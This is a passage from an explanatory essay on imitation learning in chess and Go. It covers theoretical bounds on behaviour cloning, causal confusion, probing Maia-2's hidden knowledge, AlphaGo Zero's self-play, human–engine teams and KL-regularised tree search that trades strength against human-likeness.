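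Compounding may be a smaller problem in chess than in driving. Chess players blunder often and then have to play on, so their games contain many more examples of bad positions, and how people play them, than records of careful driving contain of a car leaving the road.

### When more data removes the problem

The quadratic bound led many researchers to think that behaviour cloning was inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it need not be. They considered an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a set of policies that includes the expert's, and a reward whose total over a run lies between 0 and R however long the run is. Game results are like this, since a long win counts no more than a short one. If the imitator learns from n complete runs with log loss (the cross-entropy loss used by the chess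 networks), then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall in reward is at most

8 × R × log(2M/δ) / n,

where M is the number of policies in the set. T does not appear. If R is 1 and the logarithm comes to 20, for example, 16,000 runs keep the shortfall below 0.01 whether each run has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts runs that contain a disagreement instead of individual mistakes. The imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Counting whole runs therefore already includes the effect of leaving the expert's path. If they disagree in 1% of runs, the imitator loses at most 1% of R. Minimising log loss keeps the chance of disagreement low because it amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole runs.

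The older bound is still correct for a given error rate per step. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, independent errors would produce at least one disagreement in 63% of runs, so a policy with that error rate has not learned whole runs well. Foster and colleagues corrected the belief that behaviour cloning needs data in proportion to the square of the task's length. When every step has its own reward and R grows with T, the requirement grows only in proportion to T. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general.

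They had to assume that M does not grow quickly with T, which is reasonable when the same network acts at every step. In their experiments, networks copied other networks with the same architecture, so the copy could always represent the expert's policy. Longer runs did not significantly increase the shortfall for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. They did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert.

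Human players make different choices in the same position. For experts like this, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many runs. If the range of total reward is fixed, the bound still doesn't depend on the length of the task. But the "expert" in this result is whoever produced the data, which for Lichess games is the mixture of players. Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees only that an imitator that samples its moves will play about as well as that mixture.

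### Missing and misleading information

The result fails if no policy in the set matches the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured how far the imitator's distribution over whole runs is from the expert's, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 2. They constructed problems in which the best available policy is at distance d from the expert, but training with log loss picks one whose distance grows in proportion to d × T, so errors compound again even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If d is 0.01 and T is 100, the distance can be of order 1, which leaves almost no guarantee.

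According to Rohatgi and colleagues, any training objective that sums a separate loss for each step faces a worst-case penalty proportional to the number of steps, T. A different statistical method avoids this penalty in principle but requires an impractical amount of computation.

An imitator can fail to match an expert for several reasons. The network may be too small to represent what the expert does, as with the bishop sacrifice in the previous section. The expert's choices may depend on earlier events while the network receives only the present situation, as with the careful and careless players above. Or the expert may have information that nobody recorded. For example, a driver may slow down near a parked van because she can see a child behind it who is not visible to the car's camera. If this happens at one van in twenty, the imitator learns to slow down at one van in twenty, regardless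 of where the children are. More recordings from the same camera would not help. Chess has less hidden information because both players see the whole board, but most of the Maia networks were not given the clock.

Giving an imitator more information can also make it worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Behaviour cloning uses any input that predicts the expert's action, whether or not it causes the action. One such input is the expert's previous action, which *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) used as a test. A driver might keep the pedals unchanged from one tenth of a second to the next 98% of the time. A network that sees the previous action could then predict the driver with 98% accuracy by copying it, but it would never get a stationary car moving.

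Misleading clues can come from the scene as well. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails when someone moves the bowl.

Prediction accuracy on the training data cannot reveal these mistakes, because the false clue predicts the expert's actions well there. De Haan and colleagues found out which inputs mattered by letting the imitator act in the environment or question the expert. The planning method in *Imitating, Fast and Slow* held up much better than its rivals when the researchers added misleading inputs. The problem persists in more recent robot systems. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a robot policy to select the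 inputs relevant to its task. When the same policy received every input, it succeeded only 2% of the time, though it had also received little training with all of them present.

Causal confusion probably explains little of the gap in chess. Maia-2, for example, receives only the current position and the two players' ratings, so it cannot copy an earlier move. In driving and robotics, causal confusion is a serious reason why a model that predicts human actions well can still perform poorly when it acts.

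### Mistakes that a model could avoid

If imitators blunder because training rewards them for matching human blunders, they may still have the information needed for better moves. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on Maia-2, a single network that imitates players at eleven skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting and does not switch back at any setting above that.

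They then looked for 172 chess concepts in the network's internal activity, mostly threats to a piece on a particular square, but also forks, pins and exposed kings. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activity whether the concept is present on the board. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing, and this hardly changed between skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest without retraining. So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player who overlooks a threatened knight, the threat is usually still represented inside the network.

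A probe can find information that the network cannot use, so Jiao and colleagues also changed how the network chooses moves. They froze everything except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and retrained that layer to give the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough examples. For ratings below 1200, accuracy at finding the best move in new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained (80.0%) when the retraining used only the network's activity at the highest setting. Without retraining, amplifying internal features linked to the relevant concept raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

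These results are the most direct support for the second view. At low skill settings, Maia-2 represents the threats that weak players miss, but it plays their mistakes because it learned to predict them. A small change to the objective and one layer recovers most of the better moves.

However, the starting accuracy is low partly because the researchers chose positions where the lowest setting blunders. Each new output layer also dealt only with positions where the best move addresses its own concept, so a layer trained on threats to one square could learn to favour moves that rescue the piece there. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original in every rating band except the lowest, so together they do not make a stronger player. The researchers did not test them in games. All the concepts can be read off the current board, so the study leaves out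 the multi-move calculation that the first view emphasises.

Most importantly, Maia-2 already finds the best move in every test position at its highest skill setting, so raising the setting would have produced the same moves. The experiment therefore shows that the low settings leave some of the model's knowledge unused, but not that the model knows more than it uses at the highest setting. This does little to explain the shortfall of the strongest Maia network, which was already imitating the best players it had seen.

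## The view that strength leads away from human play

An imitator might play worse than people because it doesn't calculate or because it copies their mistakes. The third view is that programs that play better than anyone became strong by moving away from human play. If so, a designer who wants more strength must accept moves that are worse predictions of what people would play and that fewer people can understand. The evidence is better for the effect on prediction than for the effect on understanding.

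### What self-play rewards

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing itself. Training starts from a network with random weights and, in outline, repeats four steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, using a tree search of 1,600 simulated lines for each move.
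2. For every position it stores π, the share of the search that went to each move, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. The network adjusts its move probabilities p towards π and its forecast of the result v towards z.
4. The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss for each position is

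loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over all moves. The second part is the same cross-entropy loss that the chess imitators use, with the search's choices in place of a person's. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but what it imitates is its own search. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so copying it strengthens the network, which in turn strengthens the next search. No term in the loss refers to what people would play.

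Self-play training can move a program away from human play in two ways. It steers the program away from inferior moves that people favour, and when several moves are equally good, it gives the program no reason to prefer the one people have settled on. Suppose an opening position has three equally good moves, of which people play one 80% of the time and the others 10% each. An imitator that always picks the popular move matches 80% of players. A self-play program that settles on one of the three by chance matches 33% on average and wins just as often. This second kind of departure makes the program less human but no stronger, and it matters most when people have to coordinate with the program, as at the four-way stop that Jacob and colleagues describe.

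Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaGo Zero's corner play during training. It found, unaided, five corner sequences that professionals commonly play. After 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. It also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

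### Two Go networks with different teachers

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from the KGS Go server. They then tested how often each network's most probable move matched the professional's.

| Network | Learned from | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, 3 days of training | Human games | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks, 3 days of training | Self-play | 49.0% |
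| 40 blocks, 40 days of training | Self-play | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

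Because the two 20-block networks share a design, the comparison is good evidence that training to win and training to predict people lead to different policies. But their accuracy differs by only 5.3 percentage points. The network trained without human games still matched the professional's move about half the time, on a board with 361 points.

The larger self-play network belonged to the stronger program, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the smaller one did, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the human-trained network. This result is harder to reconcile with the third view, because accuracy should have fallen if every gain in strength led further from human play. The two networks also differed in size and training time, so the result doesn't show that strength itself made the larger one more human-like.

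The self-play network also seems to have predicted the winners of professional games more accurately. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although a sentence in the paper's text states the opposite. A network can evidently be better at judging positions even if it is worse at predicting the next move.

Learning from people first doesn't prevent superhuman play. AlphaGo Master learned from human games, then from self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. The 40-block AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, and in a separate tournament Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. Master also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so learning from human games may not be why it lost. Silver and colleagues did not report how well Master predicted professionals' moves, so their results don't show whether starting from human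 games kept its moves closer to those of professionals.

### How often chess engines choose human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how well engines of many different strengths matched human play. They weakened Stockfish by limiting its search depth, the number of half-moves it looks ahead, and they took weaker versions of Leela from earlier in its training. The table gives each version's accuracy on the rating band it predicted best.

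| Program | Version | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | Depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Depth 9 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish | Depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela | 1000 | 26.3% |
| Leela | 1600 | 31.4% |
| Leela | 2200 | 37.1% |
| Leela | 2700 | 40.2% |
| Leela | 3200 | 46.0% |
| Maia | 1900 | 52.9% |

(Leela's numbers are ratings on an internal scale that does not correspond to Lichess ratings.)

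Chess sites offer weakened engines so that ordinary players can compete with them, but these engines do not play like weak human players. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. At depth 15, it matched players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The best version of Stockfish for predicting a player rated 1100 is the strongest one available, even though it plays far better than that player.

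A likely reason is that depth limits and human weakness produce different mistakes. An engine that looks five half-moves ahead will rarely miss a simple fork, but it can fall into a trap one half-move beyond its limit. A weak player may overlook the fork but avoid the deeper trap because it is familiar. Stopping Leela's training early has a similar problem, since a half-trained network has gaps that no human beginner has.

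Comparisons between versions of each program support this. Maia networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. Stockfish at depth 5 and Stockfish at depth 15 agreed in 47%, and the weakest and strongest versions of Leela in the table agreed in 28%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the way Stockfish's play changes with strength is largely unrelated to the way people's play does.

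These figures also count against a simple version of the third view. The strongest version of Leela matched human moves more often than weaker versions did, and Stockfish matched them most often at its greatest depth. The strongest Leela also matched the 1900 Maia network's moves more often (63%) than those of Stockfish at depth 15 (47%). Leela and Maia share a network design, which may explain some of the overlap, but superhuman programs clearly don't all converge on one inhuman style.

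Arbitrary choices among equally good moves can't fully explain why Leela matches fewer human moves than Maia. If they did, Maia's lead should shrink in positions where one move is clearly best, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it stayed roughly constant as the difference between the best and second-best moves grew. The comparison includes weaker Leela versions that often miss the best move themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the strongest version's departure from human play comes from correcting human errors.

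Adding a search of just ten simulated lines to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, which also favours the third view. Jacob and colleagues later found the opposite with different search settings, which is the main evidence for the fourth view.

### A move whose reason is a tree

A program can match people on only half their moves and still be easy to follow if they can see why its other moves are good. Search makes those reasons hard to see. AlphaGo Zero's estimate for a move is an average over all the positions its search reached after that move. The program can display the lines and the numbers, but it has no step that explains the move in words. It also depends heavily on search, since the finished network was rated 3,055 when it just played its most probable move, more than 2,000 points below its rating with search.

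*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a chess position that illustrates such a justification. A grandmaster chose to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose, with Black's pawn now on h6.

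The point of this appears four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses nine points of material and gets six back. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but the same sacrifice would leave White lost if the pawn were still on its original square. Someone who saw only the first move would be unlikely to guess its purpose, and copying it without knowing the rest of the plan would help little.

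Jacob and colleagues say that people find the play of programs like AlphaZero hard to understand even when they can query the program's analysis. Impressions of these programs' style conflict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that many commentators found AlphaZero more dynamic and human than earlier engines, while Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, cite a description of Leela, which learns in the same way, as "alien". Neither impression shows whether a player can learn from these programs.

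McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. These emerged even though AlphaZero was trained without any human games. At least part of what the network represents therefore matches concepts that chess players already have, which gives some common ground to build on.

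### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that human players do not have. AlphaZero's network converts each position into thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and the researchers treated a concept as a weighted sum of them. To find a concept, they compared a line of play that the search preferred with several lines it had judged worse. They looked for weights that used as few activations as possible and made the sum higher at each step of the preferred line than in the worse lines. The resulting sum rises when AlphaZero carries out a certain kind of plan, but the method does not name the plan.

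Most candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. It practised on some examples and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

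Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. The student networks learned much faster from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the examples shared something a network could learn.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and the lines behind them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

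| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because whole-number changes with that pattern and total would give at least about 0.3. The evidence that the gain wasn't due to chance is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

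The study also had no comparison group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, as some of the student networks did, so the gain may not depend on the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. They doubt that the prompting mattered much, because players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

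Even so, it is the best available reply to the claim that superhuman play must be unintelligible. The players called some of the ideas "not natural" but still found more of them on a second attempt. One grandmaster could also explain part of a plan after seeing the solution. AlphaZero had moved its queen to d2, where the grandmaster had chosen a different move. The grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance on the other side of the board. These are all ordinary chess reasons, and the difficulty was in seeing that they added up to the best plan.

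The study shows less about whether people can grasp the concept as a whole. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as an imitator does, although they also saw the lines that justified each move. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind two of the puzzles but warned that their description might not capture its full depth. A player may recognise when a kind of move is called for without being able to say what the cases have in common.

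### Human-like and engine advice in one team

People can also benefit from a strong program without learning its ideas, by choosing when to follow its advice. In "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people could enter with a computer partner. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, these teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, although the programs of the time were already superhuman.

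Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams with the 1900 Maia network in the human role and a Leela network as the machine, both playing without search. If both networks selected the same move, the team played it; otherwise, a manager chose between their two moves. The first teams paired Maia with a Leela of similar strength and played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish.

| Player or manager | Average score per game |
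|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, stronger Stockfish as manager, looking one half-move ahead | 0.478 |
| Team, best result with a deeper-searching Stockfish as manager | 0.501 |
| Team, manager trained on the team's results | 0.544 |
| Team, "oracle" manager | 0.799 |

A manager that picked at random scored between the two networks, so the gains came from choosing well. A stronger manager helped little. At depth 15, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 playing the opponent itself, but as manager it barely raised the team's score above 0.5. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to an expert judging each move as if an expert would also play the rest of the game. A sharp sacrifice may be the best move for Stockfish but a poor one for a team that will miss the follow-up.

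The trained manager received only the position, not the two proposed moves, and learned from results whether to choose the human-like network or the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to explain its choices in ordinary chess terms, such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move, but found them hard to turn into rules. No single feature explained much, and a simple weighted combination always chose the same network. A deep network using the same features recovered some of the gain.

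The gains also faded as the engine improved. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the same Maia network with three stronger versions of Leela and tested each pair against stronger opponents. Both the Stockfish manager and the trained manager still beat Leela alone with the weakest of the three versions, but not with the other two. Only the oracle still benefited from Maia's contributions with those two, and it used them sparingly, which suggests that the useful ones lie in a few decisive positions.

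The oracle's results are weaker evidence than they seem for Shoresh and Loewenstein's suggestion that human-like judgement has a lot to offer even a far stronger engine. The oracle plays out both proposed moves against a copy of the actual opponent and picks the one that leads to the better result. With that much foresight, a team could benefit from almost any second player's suggestions, human-like or not. A team of two different Leela networks would be a useful control. The study also involved no people, whereas a real centaur player could query the engine and explore lines with it.

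Hamade and colleagues (2024) built skill-compatible chess agents, which are designed from the start to partner a weaker player. In that role, they can beat engines that are stronger on their own. Like the poor results of the Stockfish manager, this suggests that the value of a move depends on who has to play the next one. The best partner for a weaker player may therefore be neither the strongest engine nor the one that imitates people most closely.

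### How much of a strong policy people could learn

How far teaching could go is largely untested. Schut and colleagues tested 13 heavily selected concepts on puzzles and did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. They showed the grandmasters only concepts that a network had first been able to learn, so the study also does not show how much of AlphaZero's play this method cannot extract. The teams also note that a player who learns to find a strong move still has to handle the positions that follow.

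There is probably a limit to how much people can learn from AlphaGo Zero. Its network was trained on the search's choices in 29 million games, far more than any person could study, yet it is still rated more than 2,000 points lower when it plays without search. Much of the program's strength therefore comes from calculating in each new position rather than from general knowledge that people could learn. People can calculate too, but far less, so they should expect to learn some of its plans without coming close to its level.

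A more informative trial would divide strong players into three groups. One would study positions that illustrate a concept, another would study equally difficult AlphaZero positions chosen at random, and the third would study positions from grandmaster games. All three groups would then play full games against an opponent of fixed strength, starting from new positions where the concept applies, soon after the lessons and again some months later. Differences between the groups' results would show how much the concepts themselves improve play and whether players retain them.

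## The view that strength and human-likeness can rise together

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that a search of ten simulated lines made the Maia networks worse at predicting people. In 2022, Jacob and colleagues gave the same networks a search of 50 lines with different settings. The strongest network then predicted people better and scored 88% against a copy of itself that did not search. This result is the main support for the fourth view, that the conflict between strength and human play comes largely from what designers set a program to maximise. If a program learns only from wins and losses, nothing in its objective keeps it close to human moves. Adding a penalty for leaving those moves makes the program depart from them only where the gain in value exceeds the penalty.

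### A price for leaving human play

Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's value, which is an estimate of the reward that follows it. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the policy's expected value. The second is its KL divergence from the anchor, and λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

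A short argument gives the solution. Adding a little probability to action a changes the objective at the rate

Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ.

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving some probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. Setting all the rates equal and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

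where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its anchor probability times exp(Q/λ). If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

In an invented example, a position offers three moves, which the anchor plays with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Their values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, so the less popular moves are better.

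| λ | Popular move | Second move | Rare move | Expected value | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.549 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.565 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.588 | 0.23 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.695 | 2.72 |

At λ = 1, the program plays almost exactly like the anchor. At λ = 0.02, it nearly always plays the best move, although people choose that move one time in twenty. The program's expected value can never fall below the anchor's, because the anchor has no penalty, and any policy that scores higher on the whole objective must gain enough value to offset its own penalty. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, the program never plays it, however good it is.

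Penalties of this kind are older than the 2022 paper. AlphaStar, a program that reached expert level at the video game StarCraft II, learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from an imitation policy. According to Jacob and colleagues, its designers wanted the penalty to help the program explore and keep its strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues apply the penalty while the program is choosing a move, to keep the choice human-like.

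### When a stronger policy predicts better

If the anchor already predicted human actions perfectly, any departure from it would make prediction worse. The penalty can therefore improve prediction only where the anchor mispredicts those actions in a particular way.

The next table shows each policy's average prediction loss on two groups of players. The first group plays exactly as the anchor does. The second group plays better, choosing the three moves with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

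| λ | Loss on players who match the anchor | Loss on players who are better than the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 5.62 | 4.80 |

For the first group, every increase in strength lowers prediction accuracy. For the second, strength and accuracy improve together as λ falls to about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.1, the program keeps getting stronger, but its accuracy falls back to where it started. Below 0.1, it predicts very poorly.

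The turning point follows from the solution. As 1/λ increases, the average loss changes at the rate

(expected value of the program's moves) − (expected value of the people's moves).

While people choose better moves than the program, this is negative and the loss falls as the program gets stronger. Once their moves are equally good on average, extra strength makes prediction worse. In the example, the two match at λ = 0.2, where the program's moves and the second group's are both worth 0.565 on average. The example is tidier than real data because its players differ from the anchor almost exactly as the formula does. Real players can be better than the anchor at some decisions and worse at others, and the formula then corrects only the average.

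Under these assumptions, the third and fourth views apply at different levels of playing strength. An imitator that plays worse than the people it copies can become both stronger and more human-like until it plays as well as they do, but beyond that level, getting stronger makes it less human-like.

### How tree search applies the penalty

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search already contains a penalty of this kind. At each position along a simulated line, the program follows the move with the highest score, which is

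Q(a) + c_puct × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the lines that began with move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The second term is a bonus for likely but seldom-tried moves, scaled by the constant c_puct. When c_puct is very large, the search distributes its visits almost exactly in proportion to the anchor's probabilities, and when it is very small, the search follows the move with the highest Q(a).

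Every visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, so after many visits the scores of the different moves are roughly level. If they all equal some number α, rearranging the formula gives each move's share of the visits:

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), with λ = c_puct × √N / (A + N),

where A is the number of legal moves. (The shares count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.) Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that this is the exact solution of a problem in which the program maximises expected value minus λ times a KL divergence from the anchor. The search's actual visit counts approximate that solution.

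The approximation can be rough. According to Grill and colleagues, if the values did not change during the search, no move's share would be off by more than (A − 1)/(A + N). With 30 legal moves (A) and 49 visits (N), this limit is 0.37, which still allows large errors. They also found that playing directly from the exact solution worked better than playing from visit counts, especially when the program was limited to few simulations.

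The divergence in tree search also runs in the opposite direction from the one in the first formula. It is

Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)),

which is the program's prediction loss on moves drawn from the anchor, less the smallest loss possible. Tree search therefore trades expected value directly against success at predicting the anchor. This form punishes a program severely for ruling out a move that people often play, while the first form punishes it for playing moves that people rarely choose. With λ = 0.02 in the example, the tree-search solution still plays the popular move 6% of the time, and the exponential solution plays it about once in 2,000. With λ = 0.1, the tree-search solution gives 41% to the rare best move, against 19%. For small departures from the anchor the two solutions almost coincide. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form has not mattered much in their applications.

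Once the visits (N) outnumber the legal moves (A), the penalty weakens as the search grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The main text of Jacob and colleagues' 2022 paper instead makes λ proportional to c_puct × √N, which would mean that more search keeps the program closer to people. It also prints the penalty with a plus sign. Both look like mistakes, because the formula of Grill and colleagues divides √N by A + N, and the appendix of the 2022 paper uses a formula of the same shape.

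Jacob and colleagues used 50 simulations, which leave 49 visits to share among the moves. They also dropped A from the formula, since counting an extra visit for each legal move would distort a search this small. λ is then c_puct/7, or about 0.29 when c_puct is 2. With the same c_puct, a search a hundred times larger would have a λ of about 0.03. More computation therefore makes a program play less like a human unless the designer raises c_puct in proportion to √N.

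This may partly explain why earlier tests found that search harmed prediction. Jacob and colleagues point out that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the parameters of a standard engine, which engineers choose for strength. The number of simulations could also matter, because with ten simulations a move's share can change only in steps of about a tenth. So could the value a program assumes for a move the search has not tried yet. Some programs assume that the move loses, while Jacob and colleagues assume that it is as good as the average of the moves already tried.

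### Chess and Go with 50 simulations

In chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia networks trained on players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 as anchors. In Go, they used their own network, trained on professional games. Each network supplied both the move probabilities and the value estimates, so nothing in the search came from an engine. The table shows the share of human moves that each program predicted, and how the strongest chess network and the Go network scored when using search against copies of themselves without it, in 1,000 games per setting.

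| c_puct | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia 1900, score against no search | Go | Go, score against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
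| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Four of the five c_puct settings improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves for the 1900 network and the Go network. At a c_puct of 1, both programs scored over 90% against their own anchors and still predicted human moves better than the anchors did.

Strength and accuracy rise together at first, but further gains in strength come with lower accuracy. With scores converted to Elo differences, the 1900 network gains about 350 Elo over its anchor and 1.1 points of accuracy as c_puct falls to 2. Lowering c_puct further to 0.5 adds about 145 Elo but reduces accuracy by 1.9 points, which makes the program a worse predictor than the anchor.

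Jacob and colleagues also measured prediction loss. They calculated it with the exact solution of Grill and colleagues rather than raw visit counts, because a search this small sometimes gives no visits to the move a person played, which makes the loss infinite. The loss of the 1900 network fell from 1.440 to 1.418, then rose to 1.529 at the lowest c_puct. The 1500 network and the Go network followed the same pattern.

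Search improved the 1100 network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, even at the best of five settings. The turning-point rule offers an explanation. A network that has learned to imitate weak players well plays about as well as they do when its moves are sampled, so search can improve prediction only a little before it makes the network stronger than they are. The 1900 network is weaker than its players, so search has more room to help. The rule also fits Jacob and colleagues' finding that search helped each network most when it predicted players rated above the band it had learned from. The best c_puct fell from 5 for the two weaker networks to 2 for the strongest, which fits the rule if the strongest has the largest shortfall to make up.

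The rule does not explain why the 1900 network falls short. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, which is the calculation view, and their results for different time limits support it. For players rated 1900, search raised the network's accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. The last figure has a standard error of about half a point, but the trend is clear. Without search, accuracy was about the same at all three time limits (53.0%, 52.9% and 53.7%), so the trend arises because the version with search predicts players better when the players have more time to think.

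Part of the gain in strength comes from search removing many of the blunders that the anchor rated as unlikely but sometimes played, because both sides in the table's games drew their moves at random from their probabilities. In a second set of games at a temperature of 0.3, where such blunders are rare for both sides, the 1900 network's score fell from 72.2% to 62.4% at a c_puct of 10, but only from 88.0% to 86.1% at a c_puct of 2. Light search therefore has much of the same effect as a low temperature, while stronger search finds moves that a low temperature would not.

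Strong programs that did not learn from human games predict people much less well. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, which matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the professionals' moves, against 58.5% for the human-trained network with search. How human a program looks at a given strength clearly depends on where it starts and what keeps it close to that starting point.

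None of these programs played a person. All the scores come from games between a network and the same network with search, and a large lead in those games may not carry over to other opponents. Jacob and colleagues infer that the searching version would come closer to the players it imitates. Some evidence from games against people came later with Allie, where a uniform search of 50 lines added about 180 Elo points to its performance against its strongest human opponents. That is a large gain, but only about half of what the 1900 network's score against itself would suggest.

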